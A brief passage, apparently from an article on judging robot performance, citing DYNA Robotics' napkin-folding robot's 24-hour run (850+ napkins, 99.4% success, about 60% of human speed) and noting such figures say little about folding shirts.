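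DYNA Robotics came fairly close to this standard with a much more modest task. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, succeeding 99.4% of the time at roughly 60% of human speed. A laundry could use these figures to help decide whether to buy the robot, but they show very little about whether it could fold a shirt.
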